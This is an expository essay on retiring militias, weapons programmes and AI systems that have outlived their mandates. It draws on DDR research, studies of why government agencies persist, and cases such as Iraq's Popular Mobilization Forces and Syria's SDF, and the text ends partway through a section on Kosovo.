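# Retiring armed groups, weapons and AI systems that have outlived their purpose

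## What retiring a force or a capability involves

Retiring an armed force, a weapon or an AI system means ending its ability to operate and making it hard to restore. Governments and other organisations might raise a militia to hold a district during a war, start a weapons programme to match a rival's, or deploy a software agent to clear a backlog of claims. The mandate is the task and the authority to carry it out. The fighters may still draw pay, the weapons still fire and the software still run long after the mandate has ended.

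Part of a mandate can also end before the rest. In 1989 the United Nations sent an observer group known as ONUCA to Central America. According to UN Peacekeeping, the Security Council widened ONUCA's mandate in March and April 1990 so that it could help demobilise the Nicaraguan Resistance, the rebels known as the Contras. That job was over by July, but ONUCA continued its original tasks and closed in 1992.

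Pauses, reductions and changes of name can look like retirement but fall short of it. A pause stops the activity but leaves the means in place. A militia under a ceasefire keeps its officers, rifles and camps, and one order can restart it. A reduction makes a force or capability smaller without ending it. Between 1954 and 1958, China cut the People's Liberation Army from 5 million soldiers to 2.5 million, which *Reintegration Around the World* (Kaplan, 2024) lists as the largest programme of its kind. A change of name keeps the same people in charge of the same means, and can be hard to tell from real change. After South Africa's 1994 elections, the new government merged the apartheid-era army and the fighters of the liberation movements into a new national force. Kaplan reports that the old army dominated the merger and that some people suspected the new force was the old one under a new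 name. To settle such a question, an observer has to compare the officers, units and arsenal before and after the change.

### Disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration

Much of the practical knowledge about retiring armed groups comes from programmes of disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration (DDR). The United Nations' *Disarmament, demobilization and reintegration* (2006), a report by the Secretary-General, gives the standard definitions, which the General Assembly adopted. Disarmament means collecting, recording, controlling and disposing of the weapons, ammunition and explosives that fighters, and often civilians, hold. Demobilisation is the formal discharge of active fighters from their force, usually through a camp or a processing centre. It includes short-term help called reinsertion (food, clothes, cash allowances, brief training), which lasts a year at most. Reintegration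 is the slower process in which former fighters acquire civilian status and find steady work. It has no fixed end and happens mostly where they settle.

The United Nations (2000), in *The Role of United Nations Peacekeeping in Disarmament, Demobilization and Reintegration*, had described demobilisation a little differently, as the process in which the warring parties begin to disband their military structures. The difference matters in practice because a programme can discharge a thousand fighters one by one and leave their chain of command intact. Full demobilisation has to both release the fighters and dissolve the command over them.

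ONUCA was the first UN peacekeeping operation to take on disarmament and demobilisation. Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis (2010), in *Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration Programs*, trace the early growth of such work to a practical worry among the governments that funded World Bank programmes: "how do we deal with these people". In the mid-1990s, policy analysts then set out how disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration (DDR) should bring stability and prosperity. Donors adopted it as good practice almost at once, although Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis point out that many of the assumptions behind it had never been tested.

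Early DDR programmes were often disorderly. In 2006 the United Nations conceded that its agencies had planned DDR separately and sometimes competed, and that disillusioned former fighters in Sierra Leone and Haiti had taken up arms again. In response, fifteen UN bodies wrote a common set of standards and published it that year. The Inter-Agency Working Group on DDR's *Briefing Note for Senior Managers* (2019) describes a revision of the standards that began in 2017 and ended with their relaunch in November 2019.

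The revised standards are more explicit about when a full programme can work. *The UN Approach to DDR* lists four preconditions: a signed ceasefire or peace agreement, trust in the peace process, the parties' willingness to take part, and a minimum of security. Many current conflicts do not meet them, because some groups sign while others refuse and new groups keep forming. In these conflicts, the UN now offers smaller measures, such as interim control of weapons, local projects to reduce violence, and support for people who leave an armed group while the war continues.

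The number of programmes depends on the definition used. Kaplan found 149 in 54 countries between 1953 and 2020, with more than 5 million participants and more than US$6 billion in spending. He counts any programme that includes disarmament, demobilisation, reinsertion or reintegration, and only 17 of the 149 combined all four. China's army cut accounts for about half of the participants. Sharif's *Why do Armed Groups Return to War after Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration?* (2026) documents 83 programmes between 1980 and 2020. In Kaplan's data, the numbers of new and active programmes peaked around 2000 and have gradually declined since.

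Some peace agreements also include only part of the DDR process. Palik, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2025), in *Disarmament, demobilization, and reintegration in peace agreements (1975–2021)*, found at least one DDR component in 47 per cent of agreements and the full set in 26.9 per cent. "A DDR programme" may therefore mean only a weapons collection, or a training scheme for people who never handed in a weapon. A claim that DDR works or fails needs to specify which components the programme included.

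### The order of work

An invented militia of 1,000 fighters illustrates the steps. A provincial governor raised it during a civil war to guard a mine and its access road. The war has ended and the police could now guard the mine, but the militia still runs its checkpoints.

Retiring a militia starts with finding out what keeps it going. This may be the tolls its commanders collect on the road or the fighters' fear of a neighbouring militia, and each needs a different remedy. The government then has to choose whether to disband the militia, absorb it into the army, convert it to a civilian purpose or break it by force. Unless the government uses force, both sides have to agree on what the fighters give up, what they get in return, the order in which this happens and who monitors compliance.

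The United Nations advised in 2000 that the parties to a conflict should disclose the size and location of their forces, and the number, type and location of their weapons, during peace negotiations. They should also agree on the sites and the timetable. Some peace agreements contain only a general promise to demilitarise and leave the details for later. The UN accepted that negotiators sometimes have no responsible alternative, but warned that vagueness carries its own risks.

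The next step is to count the fighters and weapons, which has to happen before collection begins. Millen (2021), in *DDR Programs for Military Practitioners*, calls accurate numbers of both the crux of DDR because they determine how many sites a programme needs and how large. The count is also needed to work out what share of its weapons the militia has handed in. If it hands in 720 rifles, that is 90 per cent of the total if it owned 800, but only 60 per cent if it owned 1,200, with 480 rifles still uncollected.

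People are also hard to count. South Africa's two main liberation armies had an estimated 42,466 fighters between them, according to Kaplan, and about 25,000 went to the demobilisation assembly points. Thousands therefore went from war to peace outside the official process. They did not all refuse to take part, because the process also left out some former fighters.

The fighters then give up their weapons. According to ZIF's *Disarmament, Demobilization and Reintegration (DDR)*, they usually register and disarm at a temporary camp, then move to another camp for the rest of their demobilisation. Someone outside the militia checks what was collected against what the militia declared. The fighters then go home or to new work, and monitoring begins in case they try to re-form. Disarmament and demobilisation together can take as little as a few weeks, but reintegration takes years. Millen considers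 reintegration the most important phase, and observes that it has received the least attention and often ends early because the money runs out.

The order is a guide to which steps depend on which, but the steps overlap in time. The United Nations cautioned against treating DDR as a simple sequence of events. Counting starts during the negotiations, verification runs alongside collection, and planners have to prepare for reintegration long before the first fighter goes home. If they start looking for jobs only after the weapons are collected, large numbers of fighters will be left idle in camps.

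### People, equipment and know-how

Even after all this, part of the force or capability may survive. It helps to consider the people and their chain of command, the equipment, and the know-how separately, because any one of the three can outlast the others.

Suppose the militia has 800 rifles, and 20 of its 1,000 fighters can build roadside bombs. If the government destroys every rifle and the bomb-makers emigrate, the company commanders may still have everyone's telephone number, lend their men money and settle their quarrels. The hardest thing to build from nothing is a group of a thousand people who will turn up when called. The militia would still have that, so it could replace its weapons and specialists in a few months if it had the cash.

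In another version, the commanders leave politics, the fighters scatter and lose touch, and the bomb-makers are gone, but 300 rifles remain in a cache behind the mine. Although nobody is left to use them as the militia did, a gang with no connection to the old war can dig them up.

An armed group can dissolve its command and melt down its rifles while its 20 bomb-makers settle quietly in different towns. Inspectors will find nothing to confiscate, but each bomb-maker can teach the skill to others without losing it.

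Disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration (DDR) programmes address a force's equipment, command and skills, though not equally well. Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis list several ways such programmes might lower the risk of renewed war, including making weapons scarcer, dispersing former fighters to disrupt their networks, and offering them a living unrelated to conflict. They describe the danger after a civil war as armed people with few alternatives to practising their "violent skill-sets". Disarmament deals with the equipment and demobilisation with the command, but neither can remove a fighter's skills. Reintegration can at most give fighters an alternative to using those skills, and its results have been mixed so far.

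### The AI terms

Retiring AI systems raises some of the same problems, which four terms help explain. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools over many steps with limited supervision. It might, for example, read incoming invoices, query a database and issue payments. A credential is the password, key or digital token that gives the agent access to those other systems. Withdrawing it, known as revocation, shuts the agent out even if its program is still running. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

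The militia's three remnants have rough counterparts in AI systems. Compute is equipment, heavy and countable. A credential is more like a commission from the governor, since it carries the authority to act, and anyone who finds it can use it if it stays valid after the agent has gone. Weights fit less neatly. Their owner can delete them, as a government can melt a rifle, but a thief can copy them and leave the original untouched, so in that respect they are more like know-how. Switching off a model but keeping its weights on a disk only pauses it. There are also the engineers who run the system and the staff who have come to rely on it and may well want it back.

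### Tests of success

Retirement has succeeded if the thing cannot act, others can confirm that it cannot, and it stays that way.

The test of inability is whether the means to act remain, whatever anyone intends. A militia that has promised to stop fighting but kept its rifles fails the test. Inability is a matter of degree, because people can rebuild almost anything with enough time and money. A sensible measure is how long restoration would take and how visible it would be. If commanders could reassemble the militia in a weekend, it has not been retired. If they would need six months of openly recruiting and buying weapons, the government would have time to notice and respond.

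Someone with no stake in the answer has to confirm the retirement, working from a record. A commander may truthfully report that his armoury is empty, but his rivals cannot base their plans on his word. This is why the UN definition of disarmament includes documentation, and why peacekeepers often supervise the handover and take custody of the weapons.

Durability is the hardest of these to establish, and the evidence on it is thin. Kaplan found significant re-recruitment into armed groups in 23 of the 149 programmes he studied. The true number may well be higher, because he found formal evaluations for only 49. He also cautions that nobody has yet compared the figure with re-recruitment in places that had no programme. Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis complained in 2010 that studies tended to credit DDR whenever a programme ran and war did not return, although other causes could explain the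 peace.

Colombia's 1953 programme, the earliest that Kaplan identified, shows that a programme can succeed in collecting weapons and still fail to end a conflict. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla took power in a coup that year and offered amnesty and aid to the armed groups in a civil conflict that killed an estimated 200,000 people. More than 3,500 people demobilised, and in September the guerrillas of the eastern plains turned in their arms. Most of the peasant self-defence groups under Communist Party influence did not take part. In 1955 the army attacked groups that had not demobilised, which convinced guerrillas elsewhere that they were safer armed. The government also broke promises to those who had disarmed. When Rojas Pinilla resigned in 1957, scattered guerrilla groups remained and the conflict had spread over large parts of the country.

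## Finding out why it has outlived its purpose

Closing the invented mining militia's tollgates would not clear its checkpoints if its fighters stay because they fear the neighboring militia. The best evidence of what a force depends on is usually what its members did when one of its supports weakened.

### Causes and their signs

Armed groups most often outlive their purpose because their fighters need the income. Fighters with no other trade lose their wages when peace comes, so they look for a new employer or take what they need. A group like this changes employers easily, makes few political demands and causes the most trouble just after the pay stops.

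The mercenary companies of fourteenth-century France kept operating after the kings who had employed them made peace. In May 1360 English and French negotiators agreed terms at Brétigny, near Chartres, and the two kings stopped fighting for nine years. They also stopped paying most of their soldiers, many of whom had lived for years on wages, ransoms and protection money from villages. The men stayed together under their captains. At the end of 1360 several companies seized Pont-Saint-Esprit, a town on the Rhône from which they could threaten the papal court at Avignon. Pope Innocent VI proclaimed a crusade against them, then paid many of them to fight in Italy. Others destroyed a French royal army at Brignais, near Lyon, in April 1362. In 1365 the French commander Bertrand du Guesclin led a large number into Spain to fight in a Castilian civil war, but many were back in France within three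 years, when that work ran out.

Independent income, such as the money Colombia's paramilitaries made from cocaine, is harder to deal with because commanders receive it whether or not any government wants them. A force with its own income keeps operating after its official budget stops, and holds on to a mine, port or border crossing long after the place has lost its military value.

An outside patron can also sustain a force, as Iran has done with Lebanon's Hezbollah. The usual signs are weapons that the group could not make or afford, and policy changes that follow a foreign visit.

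Fighters who fear their enemies respond more to security guarantees, or to seeing a rival disarm, than to cash. The Colombian guerrillas who kept their rifles after the army's attacks of 1955 had good reason to. But any commander can claim to be afraid, even if his real motive is profit from oil. A useful check is whether he makes new demands after getting what he asked for.

Some forces survive because their leaders can block the state from acting. These leaders may hold ministries or seats in parliament, or command enough armed men near the capital. When the government announces deadlines, nobody enforces them, or the officials who try lose their posts.

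Finally, a force may have resources that suit new tasks. The sign is that people with no stake in the original mandate start asking for its services. This is common among armed groups, since rifles, vehicles and obedient men are useful for many other purposes.

### Theories of persistence

Political scientists have studied the same problem in civilian agencies, where the records are better. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) traced 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973, so only 15 per cent had disappeared.

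Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found almost the opposite. Of 426 federal agencies created since 1946, 251 (59 per cent) had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis prints the share as 62 per cent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59. Averaged over the years the agencies existed, the death rate was nearly 4 per cent a year in Lewis's data and about 0.3 per cent in Kaufman's.

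Most of the gap comes from which agencies each man counted. Kaufman compared two dates, 1923 and 1973, so he missed every agency that opened and closed between them. There were many of these. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 bodies from the first years of Roosevelt's New Deal and found that 54 per cent lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, and admitted that his choice of organisations leaned heavily towards continuity.

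Lewis's count of 251 deaths also depends on how he defined death. He counted an agency as dead if its name, location and function all changed, even if staff and some of the work carried on, but not if it merely changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining duties. Some of the 251 deaths would not count as retirement if the agencies had been militias.

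The two studies are compatible because many agencies end early, while those that survive can last a very long time. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) found that the risk of termination peaks about five years after an agency starts work. Among the New Deal bodies, 19 lasted five years or less and 20 lasted at least fifty.

Whether an agency has finished its task seems to be a poor guide to whether it will be closed. Boin and colleagues cite the US Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth century and worked on mine safety. In 1973 the government created a second agency with the same mission, yet the bureau continued for another 22 years. After Republicans won Congress, they cut off its funding and dismantled it within three months. Lewis found a similar pattern across the agencies he studied. An agency's risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher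 under a president from the party opposed to the one in office when it was created. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. He did not measure whether each agency had finished its job, so his results cannot rule out that this matters too.

Lewis's findings suggest that founders can protect an agency by how they design it. Kaufman had attributed survival to adaptability. Boin and colleagues tested the design theory on the New Deal bodies and concluded that design matters but its effects change as an organisation ages, so adaptation may matter too.

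*The Volunteers* (1957), by the sociologist David Sills, describes from the inside how the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis adapted. President Roosevelt founded the charity in 1938 to fight polio, and it paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which came into use in 1955. The foundation had then nearly achieved its purpose, but it still had local chapters across the country and volunteers who valued the work itself as well as the cause. Sills used the term "succession of goals" for an organisation adopting a new aim after reaching its old one, and he thought the foundation was well placed to do this. In 1958 it turned to birth defects, and it still exists as the March of Dimes. Few people would call that a failure, and an organisation that has outlived its purpose can be worth keeping if someone outside it agrees to the new purpose.

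Government agencies can also outlast their original purpose by taking up new goals. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) describes the Federal Energy Administration, which began in late 1973 as a response to the Arab oil embargo. Its founders expected to need it for a couple of years, but it then took up the goal of making the United States independent of imported fuel, and that goal had no obvious end.

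Celeste Wallander, in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (2000), used NATO's survival after the Soviet collapse to explain why only some organisations can take on a new purpose. She distinguished assets that serve one purpose from assets that serve many. Plans to stop a Soviet advance through Germany were of little use after 1991. A joint command, common procedures and the habit of consulting allies were also useful in the Balkans, and keeping them was easier for members than building something new. An investigator can use the theory to predict whether a force could adapt by listing its assets before its mandate ends and asking what else they could do. NATO alone is weak evidence for the theory, though, since some members still feared Russia and might have kept the alliance anyway.

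### Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces

In 2014 the Islamic State group overran much of northern and western Iraq. The Iraqi state gathered dozens of militias, most of them Shiite, into the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF) to fight it. Iraq declared victory in December 2017, but the PMF still exists nine years later. Nearly every cause of persistence applies to some part of it.

The PMF has a strong legal position because a 2016 law made it part of the armed forces, under the prime minister's direct supervision. *Who Holds the Keys to Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces?* (Taqi, 2026) describes the PMF in practice as a collection of brigades that belong to separate factions with their own loyalties, so "state control" is ambiguous. In 2026 the government told the factions to surrender their weapons to the state by the end of September. Sources close to the government told Taqi that the factions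 had agreed to hand them only to the PMF's own commission, an idea that came from the speaker of Iran's parliament. The prime minister's military spokesman defended a handover to the PMF by arguing that the law makes it a state institution. A faction could therefore comply by moving its rockets to a store that its allies run.

Pay probably explains why most members stay. PMF fighters are entitled to the same pay and benefits as regular soldiers, according to Mondaq's *Iraq's High Risk, High Reward Effort To Control Iran-Backed Militias*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Are the Iraqi Factions Facing a Financial Squeeze?* (2026, in Arabic) gives a 2025 budget of about $3.6 billion for some 238,000 members, and its sources say only 50,000 or slightly more are fighters tied to the armed factions. On those figures, the rest, nearly four in five members, have what amounts to a government job, and the government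 could offer them pensions or other posts. But it is still recruiting. Qadir's *PMF's Share of the 2027 Budget Raised by Nearly 40%* (2026, in Kurdish) cites a member of parliament's finance committee who attributed the budget increase to pensions and new hiring.

The evidence conflicts on whether faction fighters were still being paid. *Iran's Financial Woes Hit Iraqi Militia Paychecks* (Hussein, 2026) cites five sources who said that most fighters in three Iran-aligned militias had gone at least two months without salaries. Asharq Al-Awsat's sources had said in October that faction members on the PMF payroll were still being paid regularly. Both accounts could be true if the factions normally top up the state's pay. If the fighters did stay through two months with no pay at all, they had some reason other than wages to stay.

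The most powerful hardline faction, Kataib Hezbollah (a separate organisation from Lebanon's Hezbollah), may have a large income of its own. It has dominated Jurf al-Sakhar, a farming district south of Baghdad, since Islamic State lost the area in 2014. Iraqi officials allege in Cyprus Mail's *Iran's proxy in Iraq rakes in hundreds of millions through oil smuggling* (2026) that the group has run a smuggling network there, and that the crude stolen since 2021 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Inspectors reported a punctured pipeline, hidden pumps and a small refinery. A member of parliament quoted in Shafaq News' *Jurf Al-Sakhr* estimated that smugglers could take up to 900,000 litres a day, less than 3 per cent of what the pipeline carries. Kataib Hezbollah denies the charge and calls the investigation a campaign to seize its weapons. The group has kept the district closed for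 twelve years, and thousands of displaced families still cannot go home.

Iran is the factions' main patron. In Shafaq News' *PMF refutes claims of paid Iranian advisers*, the PMF acknowledges that Iran supplied weapons and ammunition for the war on Islamic State, some of them free, and that 55 Iranian advisers died in it. According to Iraqi security assessments, the factions now have some short-range ballistic and cruise missiles of Iranian origin or design. Shafaq News' *Asaib Ahl Al-Haq joins Iraq's cabinet as hardliners reject disarmament deadline* reports that the head of the Quds Force, Iran's foreign operations arm, advised the factions in August not to disarm yet and not to fight the government. The hardliners have so far followed this advice, though it also suited their own interests.

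The commanders also have political protection. Shafaq News estimates that the factions' political wings and allies hold roughly 60 to 70 of parliament's 329 seats. On 15 October parliament made Laith al-Khazali, a leader of the faction Asaib Ahl al-Haq, deputy prime minister. His group had handed over equipment from two of its brigades in August, but sources said this amounted to fewer than ten drones and no missiles. Prime Minister Ali al-Zaidi depends on an alliance of Shiite parties that includes several factions' political wings. In mid-November he clashed with one of the alliance's leaders, Hadi al-Amiri, over whether to confront Kataib Hezbollah, as Alhurra's *Iraqi PM, Badr Chief Clash Over Kataib Hezbollah Move* (2026) reports.

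Faction leaders talk mostly about foreign enemies, with some reason, since American and Israeli strikes hit their positions in 2026. But for years they had tied their weapons to the presence of foreign troops, and when the US-led coalition ended its mission on 30 September, the factions set new conditions. One now objects to American advisers and private security companies, and the factions also want Turkish troops to leave northern Iraq. Kataib Hezbollah's leader went further and defended a second armed force as normal in many countries. Hardline factions have claimed hundreds of operations against American sites since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February, and the weapons and men from the war on Islamic State were well suited to such attacks.

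Al-Zaidi's current deadline for state control of all weapons is 30 June 2027. His national security adviser said in The National's *No deadline for disarming militias this year, says Iraqi Prime Minister's aide* (2026) that two factions were "still a bit rigid". The prime minister took a harder line at Jurf al-Sakhar, where he gave Kataib Hezbollah until 20 November to hand over security and massed troops around the district. But *Iraqi security forces deploy in Iran-backed militia stronghold* (Nazeh, Hameed and Abouhassira, 2026) reports that government forces deployed that day under a compromise meant to avoid a confrontation.

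Reports disagree about what has changed on the ground. Two days after the deployment, local sources in Shafaq News' *Sources: Kataib Hezbollah begins phased Jurf Al-Sakhr withdrawal* said that more than 30 per cent of the group's personnel had left, the rest of the withdrawal would take months, and some would stay. They also said that army and police units had taken up important positions. Kurdistan24's *Hezbollah Fighters Stay Put in Jurf al-Sakhar* (2026) reported on 25 November that government forces had not yet entered the strongholds and that fighters were becoming state personnel without leaving the area. Even in the official account, reported in Shafaq News' *PMF confirms cooperation with Iraqi forces in Jurf Al-Nasr*, one PMF brigade handed the sector to another.

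The PMF therefore persists for at least two reasons. Most of its members need another living, which money could provide. The hardline factions have missiles, a patron, allies in government and perhaps stolen oil, so offering their fighters jobs would leave most of what sustains them in place. Their political protection looks the hardest to remove. Al-Zaidi could dismiss nine officials over the smuggling, but when he threatened the group itself, he had to settle for a timetable it had negotiated.

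### Whether the original threat remains

A commander can accept all of this and still reply that the enemy remains. The Iraqi legislator Mohammed al-Moussawi argued in September that the factions hold their weapons mainly to counter terrorism and defeat Islamic State (ABNA24, *Iraqi PM says all US military forces, advisers have withdrawn*). This is the strongest objection to retiring the PMF, because Islamic State kept some of its members after it lost its territory in Iraq in 2017, and a government that disbands a force too early may have to rebuild it in a hurry.

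To test the claim, the government needs evidence from outside the force. It can count attacks, casualties and territory under enemy control, and compare them with the levels that led it to raise the force. It can then check whether the force is near the danger. The group's twelve years in Jurf al-Sakhar are hard to explain when the enemy left in 2014. Its reported plan to move fighters to al-Qaim, near the Syrian border, is more ambiguous, because a unit there could watch for Islamic State but could also control smuggling.

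The commanders should also say in writing, in advance, what would persuade them that the threat had ended. If they set new terms after the first ones are met, the threat was probably not their main reason for continuing.

A trial can help where the records are poor. Regular troops take over one sector for six months while the militia waits in reserve, and observers compare attacks there with attacks in similar sectors. The militia could spoil the trial by withholding intelligence or staging an attack, so someone independent has to investigate each incident.

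If the army and police can meet the threat, the militia's mandate has ended, even though the threat remains. If they cannot, the government has a reason to keep some of the fighters, under officers it can dismiss.

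## Choosing whether to disband, absorb, convert or destroy it

Once a government has decided that a militia's mandate is over, it must choose what happens to the fighters and their officers. Disbanding the militia sends everyone home and closes the organisation. Absorbing it moves the fighters into the regular army, while converting it keeps the organisation together and gives it civilian work. Destroying it means breaking it up by force, usually after its leaders have refused the other options. A government can also use different methods on different parts of one force, as Iraq may have to with the Popular Mobilization Forces.

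### Disbanding

England's Parliament raised the New Model Army in 1645 to fight King Charles I. Two years later the army had won, and Parliament tried to send much of it home. Parliament owed the infantry about eighteen weeks' pay and the cavalry more than forty, but it offered only eight weeks' pay. The soldiers refused to disband, took custody of the king and occupied London. Over the following years the army purged Parliament and later expelled the remaining members.

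In 1660 the same army went home with little trouble. General George Monck had marched his troops from Scotland that winter, replaced officers he did not trust and cleared the way for Charles II to return. A new parliament voted a poll tax and other taxes to cover the soldiers' back pay, and commissioners paid off the regiments one at a time over several months. It also let veterans practise trades without serving an apprenticeship. The historian Macaulay put the number dismissed at 50,000, though later estimates are generally lower.

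In November 1663 Samuel Pepys wrote in his diary that an acquaintance had told him nobody saw the old soldiers begging, because they had taken up trades, with one captain now a shoemaker and a lieutenant now a baker. The acquaintance had served the republic and wanted to praise its army, so he may have exaggerated. The government still feared the veterans and several times ordered them out of London, but they never mounted a serious rising. Charles dismissed nearly all the soldiers, but when a few dozen religious radicals fought in the streets of London in January 1661, he used the alarm to keep Monck's regiment, which survives as the Coldstream Guards.

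The United States disbanded Iraq's army in 2003 with almost none of this preparation. Baghdad fell on 9 April. On 23 May Paul Bremer, head of the occupation government, the Coalition Provisional Authority, issued Order 2. It dissolved the defence ministry, several security bodies and the armed forces, which had had about 385,000 members before the war. The order provided for a termination payment to most of those members but set no amount or date. It treated every officer from colonel upwards as a senior member of the former ruling Baath Party, and therefore ineligible, unless he could show otherwise.

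Former soldiers protested in Baghdad, and on 18 June American troops shot two demonstrators dead. Five days later the authority announced stipends of $50 to $150 a month for up to 250,000 career soldiers, and a single payment for conscripts. The stipends would have cost at most $37.5 million a month, while the American military was spending about $3.9 billion a month in Iraq. The authority could easily have afforded the stipends and announced them on the day of the order.

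Bremer replied in *How I Didn't Dismantle Iraq's Army* (2007) that there was no army left to disband. The soldiers had gone home during the invasion and looters had stripped their barracks. Most conscripts were Shiites, and he argued that they would not have returned to serve under Sunni officers and that recalling the army would also have alienated the Kurds. He was right that no organised units remained, but the officers still knew one another and expected a salary, and some were already talking to the Americans about emergency pay. Colonel Paul Hughes, who took part in those talks, later said that well over 100,000 men had signed up for it. Even if nobody could have recalled the army, the authority could have registered and paid the men before telling them they had no future in it.

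It is hard to say how much Order 2 contributed to the insurgency that followed, because the occupation itself angered many Iraqis and Bremer had ordered a purge of senior Baathists from public jobs a week earlier. Some former officers did use their skills against the new state. Samir al-Khlifawi, once a colonel in air defence intelligence, later helped design Islamic State's structure.

England also had advantages that Iraq lacked, including a working tax system and a king whom much of the country wanted back. Still, Parliament's failure to disband the army in 1647 suggests that preparation mattered. The soldiers then had intact regiments and a grievance over pay, but by 1660 Monck had dealt with the officers and Parliament had found the money to pay the men.

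### Absorbing

Absorption, which scholars call military integration, gives former fighters ranks and pay in the state's army. The army can screen fighters individually and post them to different units, or it can take in a whole unit as a bloc, keeping its members and officers together. Individual entry breaks up the old command, so commanders tend to refuse it unless they have lost the war. Bloc entry is easier to agree on, but the commander may keep a force that would follow him out of the army.

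The case for absorbing rebels into the national army after a negotiated peace is that it eases their fear of being attacked by the government once they have disarmed. If their own officers serve in the army, they can see such an attack coming and perhaps obstruct it. Hartzell and Hoddie's *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003) examined 38 negotiated settlements of civil wars between 1945 and 1998 and found that peace was more likely to last when a settlement shared power in more areas, including politics, territory, the economy and the military. Their companion study of 16 settlements, *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003), found better prospects for peace where the parties had fully carried out the military terms.

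Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008), in *Rebel-Military Integration and Civil War Termination*, tested military integration separately from other kinds of power-sharing. Across countries, they found no reliable link between integration agreements and longer peace. They attributed much of this to poor design and incomplete implementation, so a well-run programme might still help.

Krebs and Licklider are more sceptical in *United They Fall* (2016). They argue that outside governments should stop promoting military integration after civil wars, because there is little evidence that it prevents a return to fighting and the explanations for why it should are weak. They suspect that the causation mostly runs the other way, and that a political settlement makes it possible to merge the armies. Licklider had earlier edited *New Armies from Old* (2014), a set of case studies in which former enemies often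 managed to serve together, so his doubts are more about the effect on peace than about whether former enemies can serve together.

The dispute is over whether carrying out a merger makes peace last, or whether parties who already want peace are more likely to carry one out. Hartzell and Hoddie's finding about implementation fits both explanations. Nobody can assign mergers to countries at random, so statistics are unlikely to settle the dispute. A government has a better reason to absorb a force if it needs the soldiers, or if their leaders will accept nothing less, than if it expects the merger itself to keep the peace.

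### The Syrian Democratic Forces

The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) entered Syria's army mostly as blocs, although the terms also included checks on individuals. The SDF was a Kurdish-led force that fought Islamic State with American support and governed north-eastern Syria for about a decade. In March 2025 its commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed with President Ahmed al-Sharaa to integrate it into the state by the end of the year. They then disagreed over the chain of command, and the government attacked in January 2026. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) reports that by 18 January the SDF had lost around 80 per cent of the territory it held at the start of the month.

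That day the two sides announced a ceasefire on the government's terms. Under these, SDF personnel would join the defence and interior ministries individually, according to *From agreement to dissolution*, Alalouni's (2026) timeline for the Syrian state news agency. The ceasefire did not hold, and a new agreement at the end of January gave the SDF more by providing for four brigades of its fighters, three in a new division in Hasakah province and one, for the town of Kobani, in an existing Aleppo division.

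Militarnyi's *Damascus and SDF Agree on Ceasefire* adds that fighters would join the brigades individually, after security checks, and receive army ranks. The New Arab's *What SDF integration means for the future of Syria's army* (2026) described the planned brigades as rooted in their home areas, built from wartime networks and probably led by many of the same commanders. Fighters who enlisted individually might therefore still serve with the same people as before.

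Abdi dissolved the SDF on 25 August, saying that its forces and the autonomous administration had fully integrated into the state, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *SDF formally dissolves after integration into Syrian state*. That claim is inconsistent with the available numbers. A day earlier, Al-Monitor's *SDF chief Kobane’s Damascus visit a high wire act for Syria’s Kurds* (2026) had reported that about 5,000 fighters were in the four brigades and around 2,000 more were expected to join, while the future of at least 10,000 others and their weapons was unsettled. KurdPress' *Turkey calls for accelerating the process of integrating the Syrian Democratic Forces* (2026) cites a later figure of about 6,000 in the brigades. Estimates in late January put the whole SDF at 50,000 to 80,000, though many of its Arab fighters defected during the government's offensive.

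Female fighters have had the most trouble joining state forces. The government says the army has no female component, and has offered the Women's Protection Units (YPJ) places under the interior ministry instead. In November the YPJ said the ministry would take 800 of its members in two battalions but had not given an answer on nearly 1,500 other personnel. The government had not confirmed this when VOA's *All-female Kurdish force in Syria to join Interior Ministry* reported it. In mid-November the Kurdish agency ANHA's *Technical arrangements delay completion of integration process for YPJ* (2026) reported that the fighters were still waiting for their salaries.

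Al-Monitor's *Syrian Kurdish leader Kobane* (2026) reports that Abdi, now an adviser to al-Sharaa, has since said that all SDF fighters will join the army. But on 2 December Shafaq News' *MEPS 2026* (2026) reported that he said the SDF would continue to protect Kurdish areas under its existing name and identity. That is one outlet's paraphrase of a speech, and it is hard to reconcile with the dissolution he had announced in August. Turkey, which regards the SDF's main component as a branch of the Kurdish militant group PKK, wants Damascus to take real command of the fighters and complains that integration is too slow.

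The Syrian army's experience with other factions gives Damascus reason to worry about admitting fighters as blocs. In 2025 it absorbed dozens of former rebel groups largely intact, and the EUAA reports that al-Sharaa had only "relatively limited" control over some of them. Such groups were among those implicated in mass killings on the coast that March. Rudaw reported that Sipan Hamo, the Kurdish commander whom Damascus had made a deputy defence minister, acknowledged to a Kurdish news agency in May that the army was not yet unified. Aron Lund, an analyst at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, told The New Arab that the government would probably revise the SDF's terms eventually and impose more ordinary central control. Admitting the SDF's fighters as blocs might then be a first step towards dispersing them, but Kurdish commanders who foresee this have a reason to maintain their networks.

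### Converting

In June 1999 NATO's bombing campaign forced Serbian troops out of Kosovo. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), the ethnic Albanian guerrilla force that had fought them, no longer had an opponent and wanted to become the national army. Its political leader, Hashim Thaçi, agreed with NATO that the KLA would hand over its weapons and give up its uniforms within 90 days. The United Nations, which now administered Kosovo, could not create an army for a territory that was still legally part of Yugoslavia.

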